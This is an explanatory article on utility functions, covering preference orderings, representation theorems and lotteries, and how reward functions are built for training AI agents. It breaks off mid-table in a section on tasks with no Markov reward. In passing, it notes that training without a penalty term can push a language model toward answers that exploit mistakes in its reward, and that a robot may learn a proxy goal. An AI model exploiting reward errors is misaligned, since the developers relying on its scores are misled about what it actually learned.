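# Utility functions in AI agents: why a single number is maximised, and what happens when preferences are not transitive

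## What are preferences, orderings and utility functions?

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they should choose, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. The agent can then make any choice by taking the option with the highest number. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, and philosophers use them to explain what it means to choose rationally. In artificial intelligence, the closest equivalent is the numerical score that many agents learn to increase during training.

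The theory starts with comparisons between pairs of options and then uses numbers to summarise them. Some sets of comparisons cannot be represented by numbers, so the comparisons need describing first.

An office worker has 15 free minutes and four ways to spend them: drinking a cup of coffee with one (A), two (B) or three (C) lumps of sugar, or walking round the block (W).

### Comparing two options

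Decision theorists usually define preference relations in terms of a single one, weak preference, which holds when one option is at least as preferred as another. For any two options A and B, A may or may not be weakly preferred to B, and B may or may not be weakly preferred to A, which gives four possible cases.

| Is the coffee at least as preferred as the walk? | Is the walk at least as preferred as the coffee? | Relation |
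|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for the coffee |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for the walk |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

Strict preference is what people ordinarily mean by "prefer", and indifference is a tie. In a preferential gap, which is less familiar, the two options are unranked rather than tied. For example, coffee wakes a worker up and a walk gets the worker out of the building, but the worker may have no way of trading one benefit against the other.

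A tie and a gap look much the same from the outside, since in both cases the worker picks either option. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) goes further, arguing that if every tie in a perfectly orderly set of preferences is replaced with a gap, the person who holds them is no easier to exploit than before. Unless the two relations differ in some other way, the distinction makes no difference.

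Being indifferent between two options differs from being unable to rank them, and a small improvement to one option shows the difference. If the worker is indifferent between the coffee and the walk, adding a dollar to the coffee makes the worker prefer it. If the two are unranked, the worker prefers coffee with a dollar to coffee without one, but may well still be unable to rank either against the walk. A large enough sum would presumably make the worker prefer the coffee.

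Gustafsson calls an option that is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about, and otherwise the same, a sweetening, and its opposite a souring. The test works equally well with a souring, such as a coffee that costs a dollar more. One could imagine a gap that closes at the slightest change, but Gustafsson stipulates that such cases count as indifference. Gustafsson also makes a more substantial assumption, that a gap which survives a small loss on one side survives some small loss on the other side too. If the worker is really at a loss over how coffee compares with a walk, it would be strange for the difficulty to remain when the coffee gets slightly worse but disappear when the walk gets even the slightest bit worse.

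### Orderings, and two ways to break one

Preferences are complete when, for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. Completeness is more plausible when the options are similar than when they are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a choice among investment portfolios with a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Some gaps in a person's preferences close after a little thought, because the person already had a ranking but had not worked it out, while others remain however long the person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

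The other main condition is transitivity. If an agent likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, then it must like C at least as much as A. For example, a worker who prefers three lumps of sugar to two, and two to one, must also prefer three to one.

The dollar test also depends on transitivity. Suppose coffee and the walk tie, but the walk is at least as preferred as coffee with a dollar. Because of the tie, coffee is at least as preferred as the walk. By transitivity, plain coffee is then at least as preferred as coffee with a dollar, which is false. So adding the dollar must break a tie. The argument doesn't apply to a gap, because neither option is at least as preferred as the other.

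Preferences that are both complete and transitive form a total ordering. Every option is ranked, and ties are allowed, so the worker might put C first, then B and the walk tied, then A. Preferences that are transitive but not necessarily complete form a partial ordering. The worker might rank C above B and B above A, but leave the walk unranked against all three cups. The terms vary between fields. Mathematicians often reserve "partial order" for relations in which no two distinct options tie, and call a relation that allows ties a preorder.

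Gaps in an agent's preferences don't by themselves violate transitivity. Gustafsson describes two coffee drinkers whose preferences do violate it, each in a different way. Neither can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but both can taste the difference between one and three, and both prefer three.

The first drinker is also trying to cut down on sugar, and chooses the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. The drinker therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but can taste the difference between A and C, and prefers C because it is sweeter. These preferences form a preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start.

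The second drinker cares only about taste. A and B taste alike, and so do B and C, so the drinker ranks each pair as a tie. Yet the drinker prefers C to A. This also breaks transitivity, which would require A to be at least as preferred as C given the two ties. But there is no circle of strict preferences, because only the preference for C over A is strict.

If offered all three cups at once, the first drinker cannot settle on one, because for each cup there is another they prefer. The second drinker can choose B or C, since neither has a better alternative. Cyclic preferences also make a person vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades in which they pay at each step and end up with the item they started with.

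The second pattern is probably much more common, since it only requires that people can't perceive very small differences. In the encyclopedia's version of the example, there are a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so people are indifferent between neighbouring cups, but the first and last cups taste plainly different. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) builds a theory around cases like this. It keeps a utility scale but adds a threshold, the smallest change in utility that a person notices. A person is indifferent between two options when their utilities differ by less than this threshold.

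### Putting numbers on preferences

A utility function u represents a set of preferences when, for every pair of options X and Y,

u(X) ≥ u(Y) if and only if X is at least as preferred as Y.

An agent whose preferences can be represented by a utility function u chooses as if it were maximising u. Not all preferences can be represented this way, and the theorems that establish which ones can are called representation theorems.

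Suppose the worker now has a total ordering with no ties, ranking C first, then W, then B, then A. The numbers 5, 4, 2 and 0 represent this ordering, and so do 900, 4, 3 and −20. Only the order of the numbers carries information, and a utility function read this way is called ordinal.

Ordinal numbers are enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but not between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and an obvious way to value one is to average the utilities of its outcomes. Suppose the worker must choose between a coin toss over the two middle options and a coin toss over the best and the worst. With the first set of numbers, the middle pair averages 3 and the extreme pair 2.5, so the middle pair looks better. If the number for C is raised from 5 to 10, the ranking of the four options stays the same, but the extreme pair now averages 5 and looks better.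 Ordinal numbers therefore can't determine which gamble the worker should take, because the result depends on numbers that can change while the preferences stay the same.

The remedy is to ask the worker about lotteries directly. Imagine an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes drops in three lumps and sometimes only one. How likely must three lumps be before the worker is indifferent between the machine and a certain cup with two? Say the answer is a probability of 3/4. Give the worst cup, A, a utility of 0 and the best cup, C, a utility of 1. The machine's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

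3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Since the worker is indifferent between the machine and B, B also has a utility of 3/4. A second machine with even odds of giving one lump or three has an expected utility of only 1/2, so the worker prefers the certain cup.

These numbers are cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. Going from one lump to two is worth three times as much to the worker as going from two to three. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If A were 1 and C were 5, B would be 4, and the first step would still be three times the second. Any two cardinal utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant.

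The worker's 3/4 represents which gambles the worker would accept. It does not measure how much the worker enjoys coffee in any absolute sense. Nor does it allow a comparison with a colleague who gives the same answers, because one of them may love coffee with three lumps while the other merely finds it the least bad drink available. Economists and philosophers have not even agreed on whether differences on the scale measure how intensely a person wants things (Moscati, 2023, *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*).

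### In the mind or in behaviour?

Before the twentieth century, economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, and they took utility to be the amount of it. On this view, a person preferred coffee to a walk because coffee gave more pleasure. Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should keep to comparisons. Preference became the basic notion and utility an index of it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and then the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, used preferences between lotteries to recover differences in utility without appealing to pleasure. Another economist, Paul Samuelson, had proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

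Most economists have not fully adopted Samuelson's proposal, but it left "preference" with two readings. On the mental reading, a preference is a judgement that one option is better or more worth choosing than another, and it helps explain what the person does. On the behavioural reading, known as revealed preference, a preference is nothing more than a pattern in what the person chooses or would choose. Most philosophers favour the mental reading. They point out that people have preferences they could never act on, such as preferring to win a raffle rather than lose it, and that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Someone who picks the walk over the coffee may simply think the coffee machine is broken. Defenders of the behavioural reading reply that economics does not study mental processes and has no need to.

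The two conditions on an ordering mean different things depending on whether preference is read as judgement or as choice. If preference is judgement, a person can fail to satisfy completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that completeness holds automatically if preference is choice, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them.

The behaviour of the worker with the gap counts as incomplete on the mental reading and as intransitive if we go by choices alone. This worker takes the coffee on some days and the walk on others, even when a dollar is taped to the cup, but always takes coffee with a dollar over coffee without. On the mental reading, these preferences form a partial ordering in which the walk is unranked against both cups and coffee with a dollar ranks above plain coffee. An observer who goes by choices alone, and counts two options as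 tied when the worker sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, would record the walk as tied with both cups. Since the worker strictly prefers one cup to the other, the recorded preferences violate transitivity, as the second sugar drinker's do.

Some views fall in between. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to arrive at a mental ranking if one were to compare the options. On this view, a mind can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options, just as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Functionalists identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, and will attribute preferences to animals and machines wherever the best theory of the behaviour needs them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences, strict mentalists hold that a machine has no states of mind and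 so no preferences, though its behaviour may still look like choice from a ranking.

Whichever of these views of preferences is right, the agent need not contain a utility function. Luce (2011), in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, complained that people keep describing decision makers as maximising a utility function, when the function belongs to the scientist studying their behaviour. The worker has habits, tastes and a way of picking drinks, which the observer describes using the number 3/4.

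## When can preferences be represented by numbers?

For a finite set of options with no chance involved, a utility function can represent a worker's preferences as numbers if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive, so that they form a total ordering. The proof is short because it shows how to construct the numbers.

### A proof by counting

Suppose the worker ranks coffee with three lumps (C) first, coffee with two lumps (B) and the walk (W) tied for second, and coffee with one lump (A) last. We can give each option a number equal to how many options, including itself, rank no higher than it does.

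| Option | At least as preferred as | Number |
|---|---|---|
| C | C, B, W, A | 4 |
| B | B, W, A | 3 |
| W | W, B, A | 3 |
| A | A | 1 |

The numbers rank the options correctly, including the tie. No option gets a 2, which doesn't matter on an ordinal scale.

The University of Pittsburgh lecture notes *Preference and Utility* (2018) use this method to prove the general case. Each option's number is the length of its list, which contains the option itself and everything ranked equal to or below it. Suppose X ranks at least as high as Y. By transitivity, X also ranks at least as high as everything on Y's list, so X's list is at least as long. If X is strictly preferred to Y, X's list is longer, because it includes X and Y's list does not. Preferred options therefore get higher numbers, and tied options get equal ones.

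If preferences are complete, we can also infer them from the numbers. Suppose X's number is at least as high as Y's. Then Y can't be strictly preferred to X, so by completeness X must be at least as preferred as Y.

Preferences can be represented by numbers only if they are complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any preferences that match a set of numbers must have both properties.

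The recipe fails for the sugar drinker with the preference cycle, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each cup is at least as preferred as itself and one other, so all three get a 2, as if they were tied. No other numbers would work either, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Numbers also can't represent the preferences of the drinker who cares only about taste. The ties between A and B and between B and C would require all three numbers to be equal, but this drinker prefers C to A.

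Incomplete preferences cause a different failure. Suppose the worker ranks C above B above A but can't rank the walk against any of them. The three cups get 3, 2 and 1, and the walk gets 1 because it is at least as preferred as only itself. These numbers match all the worker's strict preferences, but they also put the walk level with A and below B and C, and the worker has no such preferences. Changing the walk's number doesn't help, because any number is above, below or equal to B's 2. A single function always ranks every pair of options, so theorists often represent incomplete preferences with a family of functions instead, as Aryal (2025) describes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*.

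### Infinitely many options

Counting fails when there are infinitely many options. If someone dislikes sugar and can have any whole number of lumps in their coffee, unsweetened coffee is at least as preferred as infinitely many cups, but so is coffee with one lump or fifty, so they all get the same infinite count. If the options can be arranged in a list, another method works. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* goes down the list and gives each new option a number that fits with the numbers already assigned. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two.

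Some sets, such as the real numbers, are too large to list. With that many options, even a total ordering may have no utility function. For example, suppose drinks vary in caffeine and sweetness, each of which can be any real number. A tired worker always takes the drink with more caffeine, however slight the difference, and considers sweetness only when the caffeine is exactly equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because a dictionary orders words this way, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second.

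These preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that a utility function u represents them. At each caffeine level x, the worker prefers a drink of sweetness 1 to a drink of sweetness 0, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and the two numbers are the endpoints of an interval. At any higher caffeine level, the worker prefers even the unsweetened drink to both of these, so the interval for that level lies entirely above this one. The intervals for different caffeine levels therefore never overlap.

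We can pick a fraction from inside each interval, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. Every real number would then have its own fraction. Since the fractions can be arranged in a list, the real numbers could be too, which is impossible. So no such u exists.

The proof depends on caffeine varying continuously. If caffeine came only in whole milligrams, a drink with n milligrams and sweetness s (zero or more) could have the utility n + s/(1 + s). Sweetness would always add less utility than one more milligram of caffeine.

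In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a condition called continuity is enough to exclude such cases. Suppose a sequence of options closes in on X. Preferences are continuous if X is at least as preferred as Y whenever every option in the sequence is, and Y is at least as preferred as X whenever Y is at least as preferred as every option in the sequence. The tired worker's preferences break this condition. The worker prefers unsweetened drinks with 101, 100.1, 100.01 milligrams of caffeine, and so on, to a sweet drink with 100 milligrams. These drinks close in on an unsweetened drink with exactly 100 milligrams, but the worker prefers the sweet drink to that one.

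Debreu's theorem covers options described by a fixed number of quantities. Preferences over them are complete, transitive and continuous if and only if some continuous utility function represents them. When more of each quantity is better, the Pittsburgh notes construct the function by comparing every option with options that contain equal amounts of each quantity. For example, if a drink with 2 units of caffeine and 8 of sweetness ties with a drink that has 4 units of each, its utility is 4. Continuity guarantees that such a tie exists. The tired worker's preferences produce no tie, because the worker prefers the first drink to one with 2 units of each, but prefers any drink with more than 2 units of each to the first drink.

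An agent can violate continuity and still have a utility function. For example, a worker who likes caffeine but has a superstition in favour of exactly 100 milligrams has a utility function that jumps at 100 milligrams.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The worker's answer about the unreliable coffee machine gives coffee with two lumps a utility of 3/4 if we assume that the worker values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences make this assumption true.

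Their theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z can be lotteries themselves, and the agent is assumed to care only about the overall odds. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three prizes. One lottery has chances of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another has chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. Playing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 is equivalent to playing a single lottery with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

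The theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as before, applied to lotteries. The other two are new:

- **Independence.** Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y. Then, for any Z and any p above 0, it also strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. If X and Y tie, so do the two mixtures.
- **Continuity.** If X is strictly preferred to Y, and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly preferred to Y, and Y is strictly preferred to some other mixture of X and Z. Both mixtures must give each of X and Z some chance.

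Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU stands for expected utility. Li wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

The proof constructs u from the agent's preferences. Suppose the worker now ranks three lumps first, then the walk, then two lumps, then one. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The worker likes each outcome in between exactly as much as a coffee machine that gives three lumps with some probability and one lump otherwise. For two lumps that probability was 3/4, and for the walk we can suppose it is 9/10.

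Continuity ensures that such a machine exists. Some machine is better than the walk and some machine is worse, and as the chance of three lumps falls, there must be a point where the machine and the walk are equally good. Independence ensures that there is only one such machine, because under it a higher chance of the best cup is always better than a lower one.

These numbers let us calculate the worker's preference between two unfamiliar lotteries. Lottery S, the safer one, gives a 50% chance of the walk and a 50% chance of two lumps. Lottery R gives a 60% chance of three lumps, a 20% chance of two and a 20% chance of one. Neither is obviously better, since R offers the worker's favourite cup but also risks the worst one.

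Dean, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, explains the step that settles such comparisons. The walk ties with a machine that has a 9/10 chance of three lumps, so by independence the worker won't mind if that machine replaces the walk inside lottery S. The same goes for two lumps and the 3/4 machine. After both replacements, lottery S can give only three lumps or one, and the chance of three is

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.75 = 0.825.

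Doing the same for lottery R gives

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.75.

A higher chance of the best cup is better, so the worker prefers S. These two sums are the lotteries' expected utilities. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a lottery has expected utility p when the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

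As before, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the worker's preferences fix everything else. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives S a score of 4.3 and R a score of 4, which keeps their order. Squaring the utilities also keeps the four outcomes in order, since the walk becomes 0.81 and two lumps 0.5625. But S then averages about 0.69 and R about 0.71, so the squared utilities wrongly rank R above S.

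### What each axiom contributes

Completeness and transitivity put all the lotteries in a single order. Without completeness, the worker might prefer the walk to any machine with less than a 60% chance of three lumps, prefer any machine with more than a 95% chance to the walk, and have no ranking in between. No machine would then tie exactly with the walk, so no single number would describe the walk.

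Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Many people would say they wouldn't risk death for ten dollars, however small the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. Someone who refused every such gamble would rank lotteries first by the chance of death and then by the chance of the money. No utility function represents this ranking, for the same reason as in the caffeine case, with probabilities in place of milligrams.

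Some philosophers think preferences like these are reasonable when the outcome to avoid is a catastrophe. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, for instance, defend a lexicographic theory as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Orri Stefánsson objects that such a theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health.

Independence makes the agent rank lotteries by their average utility. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, an ordering of lotteries that is continuous in Debreu's sense already has a numerical representation, and independence adds that the numbers must be linear in the probabilities. With three outcomes, every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one outcome at each corner. The lines connecting equally ranked lotteries are straight and parallel under independence, but can bend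 without it.

Many people violate the axiom in some choices, though it seems hard to object to in the abstract. If the worker prefers a walk to coffee with two lumps, a coin toss that first decides whether the worker gets to choose at all shouldn't change that preference. The French economist Maurice Allais described choices that produce such violations in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn at random, and the gambles pay as follows.

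| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose gamble 2 over gamble 1, because they don't want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. They also choose gamble 3 over gamble 4, because they will probably get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth one more losing ticket.

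Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks, so by independence those tickets should make no difference. Without them, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. In terms of utility, choosing gamble 2 requires

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and choosing gamble 3 requires exactly the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money satisfies both.

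People with Allais's preferences can still have a consistent numerical ranking of lotteries. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in which an agent starts from a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose an agent's utility is simply the number of dollars, and the agent weights a probability p as p^1.25, which makes it somewhat cautious. Gamble 1 pays at least $2,400 with probability 0.99 and a further $100 with probability 0.33, so its value is

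2,400 × 0.99^1.25 + 100 × 0.33^1.25 ≈ 2,395.

Gamble 2 is worth 2,400, gamble 3 about 625 and gamble 4 about 623. This agent chooses as Allais's subjects did, and it maximises a number, but that number isn't an expected utility.

Another response keeps independence and changes the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than just winning nothing, because of the regret. If these count as different outcomes, the preferences no longer violate the axiom. But a similar redescription can excuse almost any choice. The cyclic sugar drinker could claim that "one lump when the alternative was two" and "one lump when the alternative was three" are different drinks, and the cycle would disappear. To prevent this, *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That restriction seems sensible,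 but describing the choice then requires judgements about rationality before anyone applies the axioms.

### Deriving the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. That suits a lottery with numbered tickets, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has no official odds of rain. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

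In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, walking without an umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The agent's preferences between bets reveal its beliefs. Suppose a worker can choose between a prize if it rains today and the same prize if it rains tomorrow. If the worker prefers the bet on today, they presumably think rain is more likely today.

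Coin tosses can turn such comparisons into numbers. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely results. If the worker would rather bet on rain than on two of these results, but would rather bet on three of them than on rain, then the worker's probability of rain is between 2/8 and 3/8. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit they leave a single number.

Savage needed six axioms to make this work in general:

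1. The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
2. States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them. This is Savage's counterpart to independence, known as the sure-thing principle, and Allais's choices violate it too.
3. How good an outcome is doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs.
4. The size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent would rather bet on.
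5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. The states can be divided finely enough to yield events of very small probability.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all six of Savage's postulates, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. Once the probabilities are defined, every act is in effect a lottery, so Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive the utility function.

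Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences about many acts, including some that make no sense. If lemonade is better on hot days, the third axiom requires "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" to count as different outcomes. But Savage's acts include every way of pairing outcomes with states, so the agent must also have a preference about an act that yields lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative that avoids these impossible acts, but in his theory preferences may no longer determine what the agent believes. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences equally well and still rank two events differently by likelihood.

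### What a representation shows

A representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected-utility maximiser. As Luce complained, the utility function is the observer's description of those preferences, and the agent need not calculate anything with it.

*Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) compares calling an agent whose preferences can be represented by numbers a maximiser to describing a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. The description fits what the machine does, but not how it works.

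Their other example concerns beliefs and desires. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and a blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, a theorem like Savage's assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and these no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls this case impossible, because beliefs and desires can't differ so completely from preferences, is making a claim about psychology that is not part of the theorem.

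A representation also doesn't show that the preferences are rational. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but put almost no limits on what an agent can prefer. A worker who would burn down the office for a third lump of sugar can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as the worker's preferences are consistent. Representation theorems don't establish whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to answer that question by looking for ways to exploit agents who violate them.

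## Why are AI agents given a single number to maximise?

Developers give AI agents a single number to maximise more because of how training works than because of theorems about rational preference. They train most agents at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a numerical score called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. People often call the reward the agent's utility function, but they also use that phrase for two other things, and an agent can have any one of the three without the others.

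### Reward, planning and description

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Suppose its developers give it one point for each item it cleans. The training process uses these points, which are a training reward, to adjust the robot's settings. Nobody needs to count them after training ends.

A planner contains a utility function and uses it to choose between plans. A kitchen robot, for example, would predict the state of the kitchen under several plans, compute a number for each prediction, and carry out the plan with the highest number.

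A descriptive utility function, the kind Luce had in mind, is an observer's summary of the robot's choices. It may not match the training reward. If the dirty plates were always beside the sink during training, the robot may have learned to clean whatever is beside the sink, and the function that fits its choices would assign no value to clean plates anywhere else.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, was trained with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. During a game, it searched several moves ahead and compared positions by their estimated result, which is close to a planner's utility function.

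Today's language-model agents are trained with rewards, but most don't use a utility function to plan. The model reads its instructions and the results of its earlier actions, then produces more text without scoring each possible future. Developers can add a scoring step, for example by having the model draft several answers and a second model pick the best. Experiments have to test whether a utility function describes what these agents choose, even if they don't compute one.

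### Adding rewards up

An agent that acts over many steps gets many rewards. Reinforcement learning combines them into a return, usually a discounted sum:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot could start washing at once, which would clean three items in each of the first two steps but leave the burnt pans dirty. It could instead start by soaking the pans, which would clean fewer items at first but more at the end.

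| Plan | Rewards | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash at once | 3, 3, 0 | 3 + 2.7 + 0 = 5.7 | 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| Soak first | 2, 0, 5 | 2 + 0 + 4.05 = 6.05 | 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25 |

Only the more patient robot soaks the pans. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, so the return of a whole sequence of steps corresponds to the utility of an outcome in decision theory. A language model often gets one reward for a complete answer, in which case the reward and the return are the same number.

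### How developers score current agents

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources of reward for language models. The first is human feedback, usually through a reward model fitted to people's comparisons between answers. The second is a program that checks the answer against a known solution, which is often possible in mathematics and coding. The third is a rubric, a list of criteria that developers increasingly write for open-ended tasks. Another language model scores the answer on each criterion, and the scores are combined into a single reward.

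Even the wish to keep a model close to its starting point ends up inside the number. In the standard method of training on human feedback, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) set it out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the model maximises the average of

reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values, and the developer chooses β. Without this term, training can push the model towards answers that exploit mistakes in the reward.

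Safety can be included in the same sum. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools, scores tool use, the details the agent passes to each tool, response quality and task completion, then uses scoring functions to turn these judgements into one reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly combines several scores into one reward for a model that predicts how an agent's environment will respond. It averages five marks from a judge model and combines that average with a pass-or-fail check in a ratio of nine to one.

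*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents trained to search for information. Their reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, with both scores running from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 0.6 for its answer and 1 for its search gets a reward of 0.85, while an agent that scores 0.8 for its answer and 0 for its search gets 0.8. With a weight of 0.1, the first agent would get 0.7 and rank below the second. The researchers tried several weights on saved attempts, including a main sample of 3,840, before choosing 0.25. At that weight, a perfect answer gets a higher reward than a worthless one however the searches went.

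### What the single number is for

To choose the best option, an agent needs a way to compare its options, and giving each one a number puts them all in order. In principle, a reward only needs to identify the best policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore argue that a reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly, since training will probably produce one of them.

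The most common training methods also need a quantity to increase. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training estimates which small changes to them would raise the expected reward. With two rewards, the changes that raise one can lower the other, as when making an agent more helpful also makes it less cautious. Some methods look for changes that improve every objective at once. According to *SURF* (2026), each run of these methods typically ends at a single compromise, where no small change would improve every objective. There are usually many such compromises, and the methods don't establish which one the developer would prefer.

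If only one agent will be deployed, someone has to choose how it trades off its objectives. A developer can do this before training by setting a weight, such as 0.25, on one objective. The developer could instead train several agents with different trade-offs and choose among them afterwards, but this takes more computing.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Much of the field takes this idea, called the reward hypothesis, for granted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

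*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything the agent observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and it is easy to construct rewards from these utilities. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

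The reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, but reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee that the reward is Markov.

Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to be multiplied by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t but not on A or B. Since preferences come without numbers, the axiom has to express "strength" through lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, for instance, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

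- heads gives t followed by A, and tails gives B alone;
- heads gives t followed by B, and tails gives A alone.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount for each experience, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every experience t and history h, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected u. The discount factor thus comes out of the preferences. It needn't be the same at every step.

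### A task with no Markov reward

Some simple tasks fail the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take each action in exactly one state. For instance, a kitchen robot might serve either coffee or water every morning and every afternoon, and should serve coffee exactly once a day, at either time.

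Suppose the rewards, after any discounting, are a for morning coffee, b for morning water, c for afternoon coffee and d for afternoon water.

| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Water | Yes | a + d |
| Water | Coffee | Yes | b + c |
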